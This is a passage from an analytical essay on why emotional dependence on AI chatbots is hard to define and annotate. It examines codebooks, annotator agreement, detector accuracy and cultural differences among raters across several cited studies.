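None of this makes the concept itself imprecise. Whether a man was born on a Tuesday is a precise question, but nobody can answer it from his photograph. A longer definition doesn't help an annotator who doesn't know whether the user has a sister. The annotator needs more information, or permission to answer "can't tell".

### Risk that builds over weeks

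"Can you help me calm down?" is an ordinary request on the night before an exam, but it may be a sign of dependence if the user has sent it forty nights in a row. Nguyen and colleagues criticize safety tests that grade one reply at a time because a single message carries only partial information about whether use is compulsive or exclusive.

Their own data show how hard it is to track behaviour over longer periods. Among the 63 participants whose chat histories had usable timestamps, the average history covered 92 days, but the median was 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours. Half of these histories were too short to show anyone coming back night after night, which may be one reason the researchers found so little compulsive returning. They also gave their detectors no more than five messages on either side of the one being labelled, so the detectors could catch a user who writes "I can't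 stay away from you" but not one who keeps coming back without saying so.

Counting flagged messages can also hide how unevenly the behaviour is spread. Five transcripts contained 61% of the user messages that showed any of the 14 behaviours, and one of the five contained 294 such messages. A system that classifies each message separately would record 294 minor events without showing that they came from one heavily involved user.

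A person's use of a chatbot can change so gradually that an annotator could read any one evening's chat and reasonably find nothing wrong. Most participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues first used a chatbot for tasks such as schoolwork or planning, then began asking it about relationships, and later vented to it. The researchers call this relational drift, a term they take from earlier work.

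OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses a related problem with "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier conversations. ChatGPT uses them when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests that spanned several conversations, the default model at the time gave safe responses 39% more often in cases of suicide and self-harm, and 52% more often in cases of harm to others. Within long single conversations, the gains were 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. These tests used deliberately difficult cases, and OpenAI doesn't publish the starting rates, so a gain of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

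OpenAI's work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional dependence, and the method may not transfer well. In a case of self-harm, an earlier message can change the meaning of a later one, as when a user mentions wanting to die and then asks about medicines. With dependence, there may be no alarming message, because the evidence is that the conversations keep recurring. OpenAI keeps its notes for a limited time and uses them only in rare, high-risk situations, so they would probably leave out forty evenings of ordinary conversation. A system that did record such conversations would have to keep notes on the emotional lives of many people who have no problem.

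### Weights and values

Anna writes, "I keep trying to cut down on our talks and failing, but I still see my friends." Ben writes, "I could cut down on our talks whenever I like, but I've stopped seeing my friends." Each shows one sign of dependence and lacks the other. A researcher might score both signs from 0 to 1 and label a user dependent if the weighted total exceeds 0.5.

| | Loss of control | Lost contact with friends | Total if control counts for 70% | Total if contact counts for 70% |
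|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Anna counts as dependent under one set of weights and Ben under the other, even though everyone agrees on the facts about both. A rule without weights still requires a choice, because requiring at least one sign classifies both users as dependent, while requiring both signs classifies neither.

Research could settle part of this. If people like Anna usually fared much worse a year later than people like Ben, that would be a reason to give more weight to loss of control. But someone would still have to decide what counts as faring worse, which is a question of values. One man tells a chatbot, "I don't go out in the evenings any more. I'd rather talk to you." Another has also stopped going out, because he would rather read. Both have withdrawn equally, so an annotator who worries only about the first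 must think a chatbot is worse company than a book. She may have good reasons, for instance that a company profits when he keeps talking, but they depend on a view of how people ought to live.

The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) called concepts that provoke this kind of dispute "essentially contested." In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, he imagines a championship in a game rather like skittles, with no points or judges, where the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, others for swerve or spin. All admire the same great team of the past, but for different qualities. Each team's supporters can give sound arguments for calling it the champions, and no general method exists for deciding between them. Gallie thought art, democracy and social justice work in much the same way. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, adds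 medical professionalism, where two camps weigh the same components differently and neither is wrong about the facts.

Emotional dependence doesn't exactly fit Gallie's account of essentially contested concepts, because Gallie requires such a concept to credit someone with a valued achievement, and dependence isn't one. However, people recognise dependence partly by how it falls short of ideals such as good friendship or control over one's own life, and these ideals meet the requirement. They are complex, people rank their parts differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as living up to them. Disagreements about these ideals therefore lead to disagreements about what counts as dependence.

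Gallie also saw that some endless disputes are muddles in which people use one word for two things. To rule these out, he required that the rivals share an original model, such as a great team of the past, and that competition between them plausibly help to keep its achievement alive. Some disagreement between annotators is a muddle of this kind. If one annotator calls a man "dependent" because he can't stop using an AI, and another because he prefers it to his friends, two labels would settle their disagreement, but not the further question of whether the preference is bad for him.

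*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the idea more loosely, for any concept with several, sometimes conflicting, theoretical understandings. Emotional dependence easily fits that description. The paper's example is fairness in computer systems, where researchers argued over rival formulas when they actually disagreed about what fairness is. Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate these values openly, because those most affected can't easily join an argument conducted in mathematics. They would also find it hard to join a dispute about emotional dependence that was hidden in an annotation codebook.

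### Cases nobody has thought of

A definition can settle every case that has come up so far and still leave the next one undecided. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this open texture in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts quote his examples, among them a cat that grows to a gigantic size and a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Our use of "cat" and "gold" doesn't settle whether the words apply in these cases. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." We can draw a line between tall and short men in advance because we know which cases are doubtful. Nobody knew that "mother" needed a more exact definition until medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it.

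Ideas about dependence come largely from drugs, gambling and relationships between people, so chatbots may well produce forms of dependence that don't fit them. Suppose five friends add a chatbot to their group chat, and one of them will take comfort only from the chatbot, and only when the others are there. A definition based on exclusive attachment assumes that time with the AI is time away from friends, but her time with the chatbot is also time with her friends.

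When a case turns up that a term's existing definition doesn't settle, Shapiro and Roberts note, people can decide how to classify it or invent a new term. Waismann, as quoted in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), considered open texture a feature of "most, though not of all, empirical concepts". Gold is as open-textured a concept as emotional dependence, and jewellers can still apply it. A codebook for emotional dependence is therefore still worth writing, though open texture is a good reason to revise it regularly.

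### Precision and validity

No definition of emotional dependence can settle every case, because dependence has no natural threshold, its signs have no agreed weights, people judge them by different ideals, and there will always be cases that nobody foresaw. These problems rule out a precise definition only if a precise definition has to settle every case.

No precise rule will pick out exactly the cases that thoughtful people would call emotional dependence, because those people disagree with one another and are often unsure themselves. Anyone can still stipulate a precise rule. For example, "Label a user dependent if he sends the chatbot a message on more than 25 days in a month" leaves almost nothing to judgement, and a computer could apply it.

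Jacobs and Wallach distinguish a construct, the abstract thing one wants to measure, from its operationalisation, the procedure that produces the measurements. Height is fairly easy to measure with a ruler, but constructs such as a teacher's effectiveness can only be inferred from things that can be observed, and each inference rests on assumptions. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess defendants, is meant to predict reoffending, which its documentation defines as a new arrest within two years. This definition is precise, but it misses reoffenders whom the police never catch and includes innocent people whom they arrest.

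Jacobs and Wallach also cite Human Rights Watch's account of a British benefits system that calculated monthly income over a rolling one-month period. A claimant paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The precise time window produced a false income even though the system added correctly. A rule that counts messages per month could go wrong in the same way if a user's worst fortnight fell across two months.

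Researchers call the validity of such a measure construct validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that it is a matter of degree and depends on the measure's purpose. A measure can therefore be good enough for a rough survey but not for deciding whom to warn. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes seven kinds of evidence for construct validity. Judged by these, the evidence for the 25-day rule is mixed.

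| Kind of validity | What it asks | The 25-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? | Somewhat: dependent users probably return often |
| Content | Does it cover the important parts of the concept, and only those? | No: it ignores comfort, control and friends |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same or a similar thing? | Unknown: one could compare it with a questionnaire on relational dependency |
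| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | Probably not: it would also flag people who use the chatbot for work |
| Hypothesis | Do its results fit what researchers already know? | Testable: flagged users should tend to find it harder to cut down |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts outside the definition? | Unknown: one could check whether flagged users later see less of their friends |
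| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | A lonely user may lose his main company, and a programmer may get pointless warnings |

If a rule defines emotional dependence as near-daily use, two annotators applying it would have a kappa of 1, but their labels would not measure dependence. The fault is mostly in the name, because the rule is an excellent measure of near-daily use.

Making a codebook more precise can also make it more valid, as when a new rule settles whether a fictional character's words count. Validity falls when the codebook's writers drop important evidence because annotators can't label it consistently. Nguyen and colleagues could have raised their average agreement by deleting the code for compulsive returning, but their measure of overreliance would then have left out one of the qualities in their own definition of it.

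Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers often go wrong by moving straight from a broad idea to a test. They recommend first writing an explicit definition that links the idea to things one can observe, and only then choosing annotators and drafting their instructions. Two well-known tests for stereotypes in language models skipped this step, so hired annotators had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. They could easily disagree about that even if they all read the text correctly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the AI benchmarks examined had a contested definition or none. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), safety tests move even further from the idea they are meant to measure, because developers first reduce an abstract idea of safety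 to a set of prompts and then reduce the model's answers to a number.

### How law and medicine manage

Lawyers and doctors have long worked with vague categories, so it is fair to ask why a safety team should find them harder. Many countries make people adults at 18, although people mature gradually. Shapiro and Roberts mention that lawyers may replace the loose word "home" with "domicile" and refer the reader to a statute. In medicine, psychiatrists using the American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, diagnose gambling disorder when a person shows at least four of nine signs within twelve months. The rule gives each sign equal weight, and psychiatrists find it useful even though three signs are not very different from four.

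A vague category can still be useful. When a numerical threshold won't work, courts compare a new case with decided ones, and annotators can use a codebook's worked examples in a similar way. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* criticises Waismann for seeming to think that only definitions draw boundaries. Annotators do learn a good deal about where a boundary lies from difficult cases on either side of it. A safety team can also send borderline conversations to a more experienced reviewer.

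An annotator judging emotional dependence has less evidence than a psychiatrist or a court. A psychiatrist can speak to a patient's wife, see him again in a month, and ask whether he has tried to stop. A court hears both sides, and its judgment can be appealed. An annotator with a dozen messages can do none of this, so her "yes" is better treated as a reason to look closer than as a diagnosis. Doctors can also check a threshold against what later happens to patients. They know how the risk of a stroke rises with blood pressure, yet national guidelines still disagree about where high blood pressure begins. Researchers on emotional dependence have far less evidence about outcomes on which to base a threshold.

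Lawmakers settle questions about values more by authority than by definition. To set the age of adulthood, a parliament has to choose between competing ideas of what young people need, but it does so in public, and voters can replace it. A company makes the same kind of choice when it decides whether preferring a chatbot to one's friends counts as dependence, and records it in a codebook that its users may never see.

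## Replacing the category with observable behaviours

A company can put off deciding whether preferring a chatbot to one's friends counts as dependence. It can ask annotators whether the man who missed the birthday dinner said he prefers the chatbot to people, rather than whether he is dependent. He said so almost word for word, so all five annotators can answer yes, including the one who sees nothing wrong with it. Several research teams now divide the category this way, into behaviours that a reader can point to in a transcript, and annotators label each one separately.

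Narrower questions also cause disagreements, but smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues have one code for claims that the AI is better than people and another for statements that it reduces the user's wish for human company. "I like you better than people" could fit either. A codebook can settle such disputes. Theirs allows several codes for one message and explains how each code differs from similar ones.

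### Fourteen behaviours and 35 harms

The scheme lists 14 behaviours that describe how a user relies on an AI and, separately, 35 harms that describe what happens to the user as a result. Nguyen and colleagues drew the harms from 69 papers on damage in relationships, both between people and with AI, and applied both lists to their 114 transcripts from 110 adults. A harm counts only if the dialogue links it to the AI, so hurt feelings caused by a chatbot are coded as a harm, but sadness that a user tells the chatbot she feels about her divorce is not. Keeping the lists separate lets researchers test whether a behaviour goes along with harm instead of defining it as harmful from the start.

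For each behaviour, the table gives the number of instances in the final labels, the annotators' agreement before discussion, and the best detector's F1.

| Behaviour | What annotators look for | Instances | Alpha | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | User discloses personal matters such as health, family or money | 608 | 0.710 | 0.848 |
| Genuine companion | User treats the AI as a friend or partner, or as having feelings | 457 | 0.725 | 0.700 |
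| Parasocial trust | User treats the AI's personal advice as credible | 201 | 0.797 | 0.912 |
| Emotional dependence | User relies on the AI for comfort, relief or closeness | 178 | 0.785 | 0.784 |
| Emotional deference | User lets the AI judge their feelings or major personal decisions | 87 | 0.803 | 0.931 |
| Distress at a broken role | User is upset when the AI departs from its expected persona | 42 | 0.743 | 0.773 |
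| Emotional contagion | The AI's words visibly change the user's mood | 32 | 0.760 | 0.909 |
| Attachment distress | User fears losing the AI or seeing it change | 27 | 0.687 | 0.955 |
| Identity integration | User describes the AI as part of who they are | 26 | 0.764 | 0.909 |
| Distress after conflict | User feels hurt or rejected by the AI | 24 | 0.583 | 0.778 |
| Exclusivity claims | User calls the AI irreplaceable or better than people | 16 | 0.712 | 0.957 |
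| Feeling less alone | User says the AI fills a gap in human company | 7 | 0.817 | 1.000 |
| No need for others | User says the AI reduces their wish for human company | 5 | 0.663 | 0.000 |
| Compulsive return | User keeps coming back despite trying to stop | 1 | 0.531 | 0.000 |

Some of these codes still call for judgement. One man told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful, and it asked his name. He angrily told it to pretend to be human for once. Nguyen and colleagues count this as distress at a broken role, a sign that he expected the chatbot to keep up a relationship with him. Another annotator might think such a bad reply would annoy anyone. The code excludes complaints about factual and task-related errors but doesn't mention tactless replies, so one more sentence in the codebook could settle the label, though not whether people ought to expect tact from a machine.

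### Codes that people and detectors find hard

For each behaviour, Nguyen and colleagues tested 24 configurations, varying the model, the examples in the prompt, and whether the model reasoned before answering. Some configurations used a majority vote of their three models. Half of the negative test messages contained some other behaviour from the list, so a detector couldn't succeed just by spotting emotional talk. The researchers called a detector satisfactory if it reached an F1 of 0.70 and a macro-F1 of 0.80. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one configuration met that standard.

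The researchers treat a detector's success as a test of whether they have defined a behaviour clearly enough. The results for individual behaviours don't fit this idea well. Annotators agreed about equally on exclusivity claims (alpha 0.712) and on treating the AI as a genuine companion (0.725), but the best detector reached an F1 of 0.957 on the first and only 0.700 on the second. For distress after conflict, alpha was 0.583, below the researchers' own standard of 0.60, yet a detector passed with an F1 of 0.778. Across the 12 behaviours that any detector could find, the rank correlation between alpha and best F1 is only about 0.34, which could easily be chance with so few behaviours.

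F1 and alpha are on different scales, but one can convert the detectors' results into kappa, which is close to alpha. The best detector's kappa with the final labels is then about 0.95 for exclusivity claims, 0.72 for distress after conflict and 0.61 for genuine companion. So for the first two behaviours, the detector matched the final label better than the annotators had matched each other, while for genuine companion it did worse. (This is a rough comparison, because one in five test messages was a positive and kappa depends on that proportion.)

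A detector can match the majority label more closely than the annotators match each other, because a majority vote discards stray labels. Suppose three annotators read three exclusivity claims and each overlooks a different one. The majority still records all three claims, so a detector that finds them all has a perfect score, although any two annotators agreed on only one claim. That score is fair if the annotators just overlooked claims. But if they disagreed about distress after conflict because they had different ideas of what counts as being hurt by a machine, a detector that matches the majority has only learned the majority's interpretation. F1 is the same in both cases, so it can't show that a definition is clear.

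The wording of the messages probably explains much of the gap between exclusivity claims and "genuine companion". Users tend to state an exclusivity claim outright, whereas affection or concern for an AI can look like ordinary politeness. One user asked a chatbot for a story about its "life as a spy" and offered to listen to its experiences. Nguyen and colleagues interpreted this as treating the AI as a companion, but the user could also have been playing a game, and their definition excludes clearly bounded roleplay.

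They also tested whether detectors learn better from examples with high annotator agreement. On average, they didn't. When the detectors did not reason first, mean F1 was 0.600 with high-agreement examples, 0.635 with random examples and 0.587 with no examples. A likely reason is that detectors learn little about borderline cases from clear-cut examples.

### Weak points in the figures

Several of the high scores depend on very few messages. The results for exclusivity claims are consistent with a test on 12 positive and 48 negative messages, in which the best detector found 11 positives and raised no false alarms. The same model, given no examples and told to reason first, found only 4, and its F1 fell to 0.500. The perfect score for feeling less alone comes from two positives. One model found both in four of its six configurations, and another never found either. The test for distress after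 conflict seems to have had nine positives, and the best detector found seven. These counts of positives are lower than those in the final labels, so the tests apparently left some out.

The score for genuine companion is based on far more data, but only one of the 24 configurations passed, at exactly 0.700. The 12 of 14 behaviours reported as detectable therefore include one that barely passed and several with too few examples to judge. The published results also seem to contain a copying error, because the three-model vote has identical scores for three different behaviours. These include a recall of 0.577 for exclusivity claims, which is impossible with 12 positive examples.

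A more serious problem is that the mismatch between the median alpha and the median raw agreement recurs in the individual codes. For 11 of the 14 behaviours, alpha is higher than the raw agreement would allow if both covered the same messages. Raw agreement on exclusivity claims, for example, was 67.0%, which would limit alpha to about 0.34, but the published alpha is 0.712. The harm code for divorce has an alpha of 0.662 but a raw agreement of only 33.3%, below the 50% expected if two annotators labelled messages by coin toss.

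The raw agreement figures and the alphas may not cover the same messages. Compulsive return occurs once in 12,726 user messages, so annotators would have agreed almost every time if the raw figure covered them all. Raw agreement is 56.2%, so it must come from a much smaller selection, perhaps the messages that at least one annotator marked. The alphas may cover the whole set. Nguyen and colleagues say they report the number of units behind each estimate, but their table gives the number of confirmed instances instead. Without the unit counts, readers can't tell whether the median alpha of 0.73 for these behaviours is sound.

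The annotators, who also wrote the paper, reviewed their combined labels before a majority decided the final ones. An annotator who sees that three colleagues chose a code may switch to it without being persuaded, and the paper doesn't report how many labels changed during this review. The F1 scores therefore measure how well a detector matches the labels the annotators settled on together, while the alphas measure how much they agreed when labelling independently.

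*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. It defined 28 codes for behaviours such as a user declaring romantic interest or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, each with up to 12 positive and negative examples and the reasons for them. On 560 messages, the researchers agreed with one another at a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several annotators, of 0.613. A language model's kappa with the researchers was nearly as high, at 0.566.

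These values are noticeably lower than 0.73, even though the annotators were again the researchers. But the chats were much more extreme, so the difference may be weak evidence about the quality of the codebooks. Moore and colleagues had tried to remove disagreement by labelling messages alongside the model for three rounds and revising the codebook wherever people and model differed. This is a good way to find unclear wording, but it may also have shifted the definitions towards what the model can detect.

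### Detectors with little or no human labelling

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, split emotional use of ChatGPT into narrower behaviours. It used 25 classifiers, with prompts based on published research and earlier safety tests. Five assessed whole conversations for broad themes, including hints of dependence on the model. The other 20 detected specific cues, such as the chatbot using a pet name or a user saying that ChatGPT is easier to talk to than friends. A narrow classifier ran only if a related broad one returned a yes, so vague categories still determined which conversations were checked for specific cues.

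The team validated each classifier on "a small set of internal conversation examples", but published neither the size of the set nor the scores. It later wrote 53 more detailed classifiers, each with its own validation set, and again published no accuracy figures. To protect users' privacy, nobody read the more than three million conversations that the first classifiers labelled. This was reasonable, but it meant that nobody could check a surprising label against the text. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) acknowledges that the classifiers are "imperfect and may miss important nuances".

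Phang and colleagues compared the classifiers with what users reported about themselves. Among roughly 400 users who had answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend were more likely to trigger the classifiers for affection and seeking support. In a four-week trial with 981 participants, people who were lonelier at the start also triggered the classifiers more often, but the researchers saw no similar pattern for people who had scored higher on emotional dependence early in the trial. Participants who used ChatGPT most triggered more classifiers and reported more dependence, so the two may be linked through heavy use. The classifiers seem to detect emotional conversation reasonably well, but there is little evidence that they detect dependence. Phang and colleagues present the results as descriptive statistics, not as precise judgements of individual conversations.

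A detector can also use a single question to test for the whole category. In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025) asked the language model Claude after every message whether the user and chatbot had a parasocial relationship, meaning a one-sided attachment. They asked five times and counted the yeses. Claude had also written the 30 test dialogues. Ten showed a parasocial relationship, ten showed a chatbot that flattered the user without one, and ten showed neither.

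| Yeses needed to flag a dialogue | Parasocial (of 10) | Flattering only (of 10) | Neither (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| At least three | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| At least one | 10 | 9 | 3 |

The perfect result under unanimity mainly shows that Claude can recognise dialogues that Claude wrote on request. No person labelled the dialogues, and five answers from one model can't replace five annotators, who might have different standards. The parasocial dialogues must also have been blatant, because the detector flagged them after 2.2 messages on average. It flagged one on the user's first message, which said that the media lies and the chatbot was now the only source the user trusted. That sounds more like misplaced trust in information than attachment. With a majority vote, Claude mistook flattery for a parasocial relationship in six dialogues out of ten. Rath and colleagues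 asked only one broad question, so the answers don't show which behaviour misled it. Separate codes for flattery and attachment would have shown that.

### Putting the behaviours back together

Nguyen and colleagues state that none of their 14 behaviours establishes dependence or harm by itself. The most frequent one is sharing one's private life, which people also do in casual relationships, such as with a hairdresser. They think the risk lies in behaviours that recur and combine, for example when a user treats the AI as a companion and also defers to its judgement. But they don't say which combinations are enough or how often they must recur, and they advise against merging the behaviours into a single overreliance score. A safety team that wants to know whether a user is dependent still needs a rule for combining the behaviours.

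The simplest rule is that one sign is enough. In their trial, Phang and colleagues counted a cue as present in a conversation if any message triggered the classifier, which they note produces more false alarms in long conversations. A classifier that wrongly flags one message in a hundred will flag about 10% of harmless ten-message conversations and 63% of harmless hundred-message ones. To correct for this, they estimated how often a fixed number of randomly chosen messages would include a flagged one. The heaviest users' scores fell relative to the others, but the overall pattern remained. A rule that flags a user for any one of 14 behaviours would have the same weakness and would wrongly flag talkative people most often.

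Averaging avoids that problem but requires weights. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who grew steadily more attached to a chatbot. Two models then scored the chatbot's replies from 0 to 3 on seven signals of whether it encouraged this attachment. The overall score uses six of the signals in three groups: one signal for accepting that the chatbot has human qualities, two for affection and three for dependency. Singh and colleagues call the score an unweighted mean, but they average within each group first, so accepting human qualities counts three times as much as encouraging the user to hand over decisions. If every other signal is 0, a 3 for accepting human qualities gives an overall score of 1.0, while a 3 for handing over decisions gives 0.33. They may have good reasons for weighting the signals this way, but calling the mean "unweighted"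 makes the choice easy to miss.

Combining signals didn't make the two judges agree either. They ranked the 800 conversations similarly, with a correlation of 0.80 on the overall score, but reached opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 preplanned comparisons. The judges used the low end of the scale differently, which a rank correlation doesn't capture. A clearer line between a 0 (a reply that maintains boundaries) and a 1 (a neutral reply) might remove much of this difference. Two of the three dependency signals also had correlations below 0.5, and the team's own rule would have excluded them if the team had applied it to the final results as well as the pilot.

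Evidence about harm could help set the weights. In the data from Nguyen and colleagues, treating the AI as a genuine companion coincided with a harm 27 times, more than any other behaviour, but it was also very common. Emotional deference coincided with harm at about four times the rate, 23 times per 100 instances against 6 for companionship. This is weak evidence for giving deference more weight, because the harms came from only 12 people and one of them, "dependency", overlaps with the behaviours by definition. Following users for longer could show which combinations of behaviours come before harm, but weighing that harm against the comfort a user got would still be a question of values.

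A developer may not need an overall judgement of a user's behaviours to choose a mild response. If a user keeps asking the AI to judge his feelings, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the AI could first ask what he thinks, which only requires the developer to know that he keeps asking. They want stronger evidence before a company does anything more intrusive, such as restricting a user's access, and by then someone has to judge the behaviours as a whole. Five annotators could agree on every code for the man who missed the dinner and still split three to two on whether he has a problem.

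## How annotators' values and culture shape labels

An annotator may label the man who missed the dinner "dependent" because she thinks nobody should prefer a machine to a friend, or because she clicked the wrong button. The label is the same either way, so a developer who wants to know whether annotators differ in their values first has to rule out other explanations, such as mistakes.

### Four causes of disagreement

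*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) divides disagreement over safety labels into failures to carry out the task properly, ambiguity in the policy, and differences in values. An explanation of disagreement over emotional dependence also needs a fourth cause, missing context, because much of the evidence lies outside the transcript.

| Cause | How it could affect the man's label | Test |
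|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator means to answer no and clicks yes | Ask the same person to label the conversation again |
| Unclear rule | Two annotators differ over whether one missed dinner is enough | Put the answer in the rule and see whether they then agree |
| Missing context | One assumes he rarely sees his friends, another that he saw them yesterday | Give both the same facts about his week |
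| Value difference | Both think he prefers the chatbot, but only one thinks that is bad | Model each annotator's labels and look for a consistent pattern |

Each test can mislead. Someone who relabels a conversation after an hour may remember her first answer. Someone who misread the instructions will probably misread them again, so relabelling catches careless clicks but not consistent mistakes. A clearer rule may just tell annotators which side to take, so it helps to ask them afterwards whether they agree with the rule. More context can create new disagreement. If annotators learn that the man has been depressed, one may think the chatbot is helping him and another may think it is putting him in danger.

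The causes also overlap. Oesterling and colleagues point out that an apparent ambiguity may turn out to be a disagreement about values.

### American raters and chatbot safety

Most labelled datasets have three to five labels per item, which is too few to show whether a dissenting annotator is careless or speaks for many people. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They removed 19 raters whose work looked careless, for example because they rushed or gave every conversation the same label. For each conversation, the remaining 104 raters answered 16 questions about harms such as dangerous advice and bias, and a single "yes" from a rater made that rater's label "unsafe". About 60% of their ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe", and the rest were "unsure".

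Trust and safety experts, who write rating guidelines for a living, labelled the same conversations as the crowd. The majority of the crowd disagreed with the experts on 34% of them, nearly always because the expert saw a danger that the crowd didn't. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) puts the chance-corrected agreement between the two groups at only 0.20.

Some of this gap probably has little to do with values. In one conversation a user talked excitedly about setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July, and the chatbot joined in. The experts labelled it unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods, which few raters would guess without knowing the company's policy. Agreement was lowest, at 0.13, on whether a reply broke policy-specific guidelines, compared with 0.40 for political affiliation.

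Background seems to matter more in another conversation, where a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answered "Great!" Wang and colleagues report that 71% of Black raters and 44% of White raters called the reply unsafe. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, give 70% and 36% for the same conversation, and suggest that the history of racial violence in America explains the difference. That is plausible, but raters of the same race also disagreed with each other. Across all 350 conversations, agreement with the experts differed little between racial groups, ranging from 0.16 for White raters to 0.22 for Latine raters.

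Homan and colleagues added 990 conversations, as well as raters from India, which brought the number of raters to 252. A statistical model that included only the identities of the rater and the conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. So the raters' backgrounds explained very little once the model included each rater's identity.

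The paper also reports that these added factors explain 28% of the variation by themselves. That figure includes the effect of the data collection phase, which made the largest difference of all, so it isn't the share due to demographics. The phases used different raters, and the last one also used different conversations.

Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations of the two did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem. An average for "Asian women" would have hidden both results. Age also had a strong effect, but the text and a figure caption contradict each other about its direction.

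### Offensive language in 21 countries

For *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated 40 English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", then answered a questionnaire about moral values. The researchers chose many of the roughly 4,500 comments because earlier annotators had disagreed about them.

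An earlier paper on the same data, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), found statistically significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Average ratings were highest in the Arab region, at 1.19, and lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and nearby countries), at 0.80. The gap of 0.39 points is only about 0.3 of the standard deviation of ratings within a region.

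Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, about eleven times as much as differences between countries (2.9%) and regions (0.7%) combined. Not all of the individual variance is due to values, because some people use the top of any scale freely and others rarely do, even when they feel the same about a comment.

The researchers also tested whether a clearer rule would reduce regional differences by giving half the participants a definition of "extremely offensive" and letting the other half rely on their own idea of it. The F-statistic, which compares the variation between regions with the variation within them, was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it. The definition removed some of the regional difference but left most of it. It covered only one end of the scale, so a full codebook with worked examples might reduce the difference further.

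Another part of what looks like a cultural difference may be a difference in how much context participants had. Participants could answer that they didn't understand a comment, and those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa. Americans probably didn't find English comments, some of them about American politics, harder to follow than Ghanaians did, so some participants elsewhere may have guessed rather than admit confusion.

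The questionnaire gives more direct evidence about values. One of its six scales measures Care, the wish to protect others from harm. Participants who scored one point above their country's average on this five-point scale rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For Purity, which concerns bodily and spiritual contamination, the increase was 0.05 points. These effects are reliable but small. A country's average Care score had no clear effect, but with only 21 countries, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

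### The danger of giving a group one view

In the D3CODE data, annotators from the same region agreed only slightly more than those from different regions. For Latin America, chance-corrected agreement was 0.13 within the region and 0.11 with annotators from elsewhere. If a developer hired one Brazilian annotator to represent Brazil, the labels would mostly reflect that person's individual judgment.

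Davani and colleagues also list comments that most annotators in some regions found offensive and most in others did not. The regions split four to four on a comment about transgender athletes. But as few as three people from a region may have rated a given comment. If annotators everywhere were equally likely to find a comment offensive or not, the eight regions' majorities would still split four to four 27% of the time by chance. These examples are therefore much weaker evidence about regional culture than the averages, which rest on thousands of ratings.

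Small groups cause a similar problem. Homan and colleagues estimated that raters of "Other" race were 2.6 times more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" rating. The group's seven members had little in common beyond falling outside the other categories: four were Middle Eastern or North African, two had declined to state their race, and one had chosen "Other".

Newer studies also find that a trait can have a noticeable effect and still explain little of the overall disagreement. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that Black annotators' odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of White annotators. Yet differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, leaving 8% for demographics and error together. This is possible because the same odds ratio can change the share of annotators who call a tweet sexist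 by a lot or a little, depending on the tweet. It implies that if half of White annotators would call a tweet sexist, 85% of Black annotators would, but if only one White annotator in a thousand would, between five and six Black annotators in a thousand would.

The 92% for tweets and the 39.5% for individuals in D3CODE come from different tasks, and the choice of texts can explain much of such a gap. Annotators matter more when researchers choose comments that have already divided people. Borderline cases of emotional dependence resemble those comments more than a random sample of chatbot conversations would.

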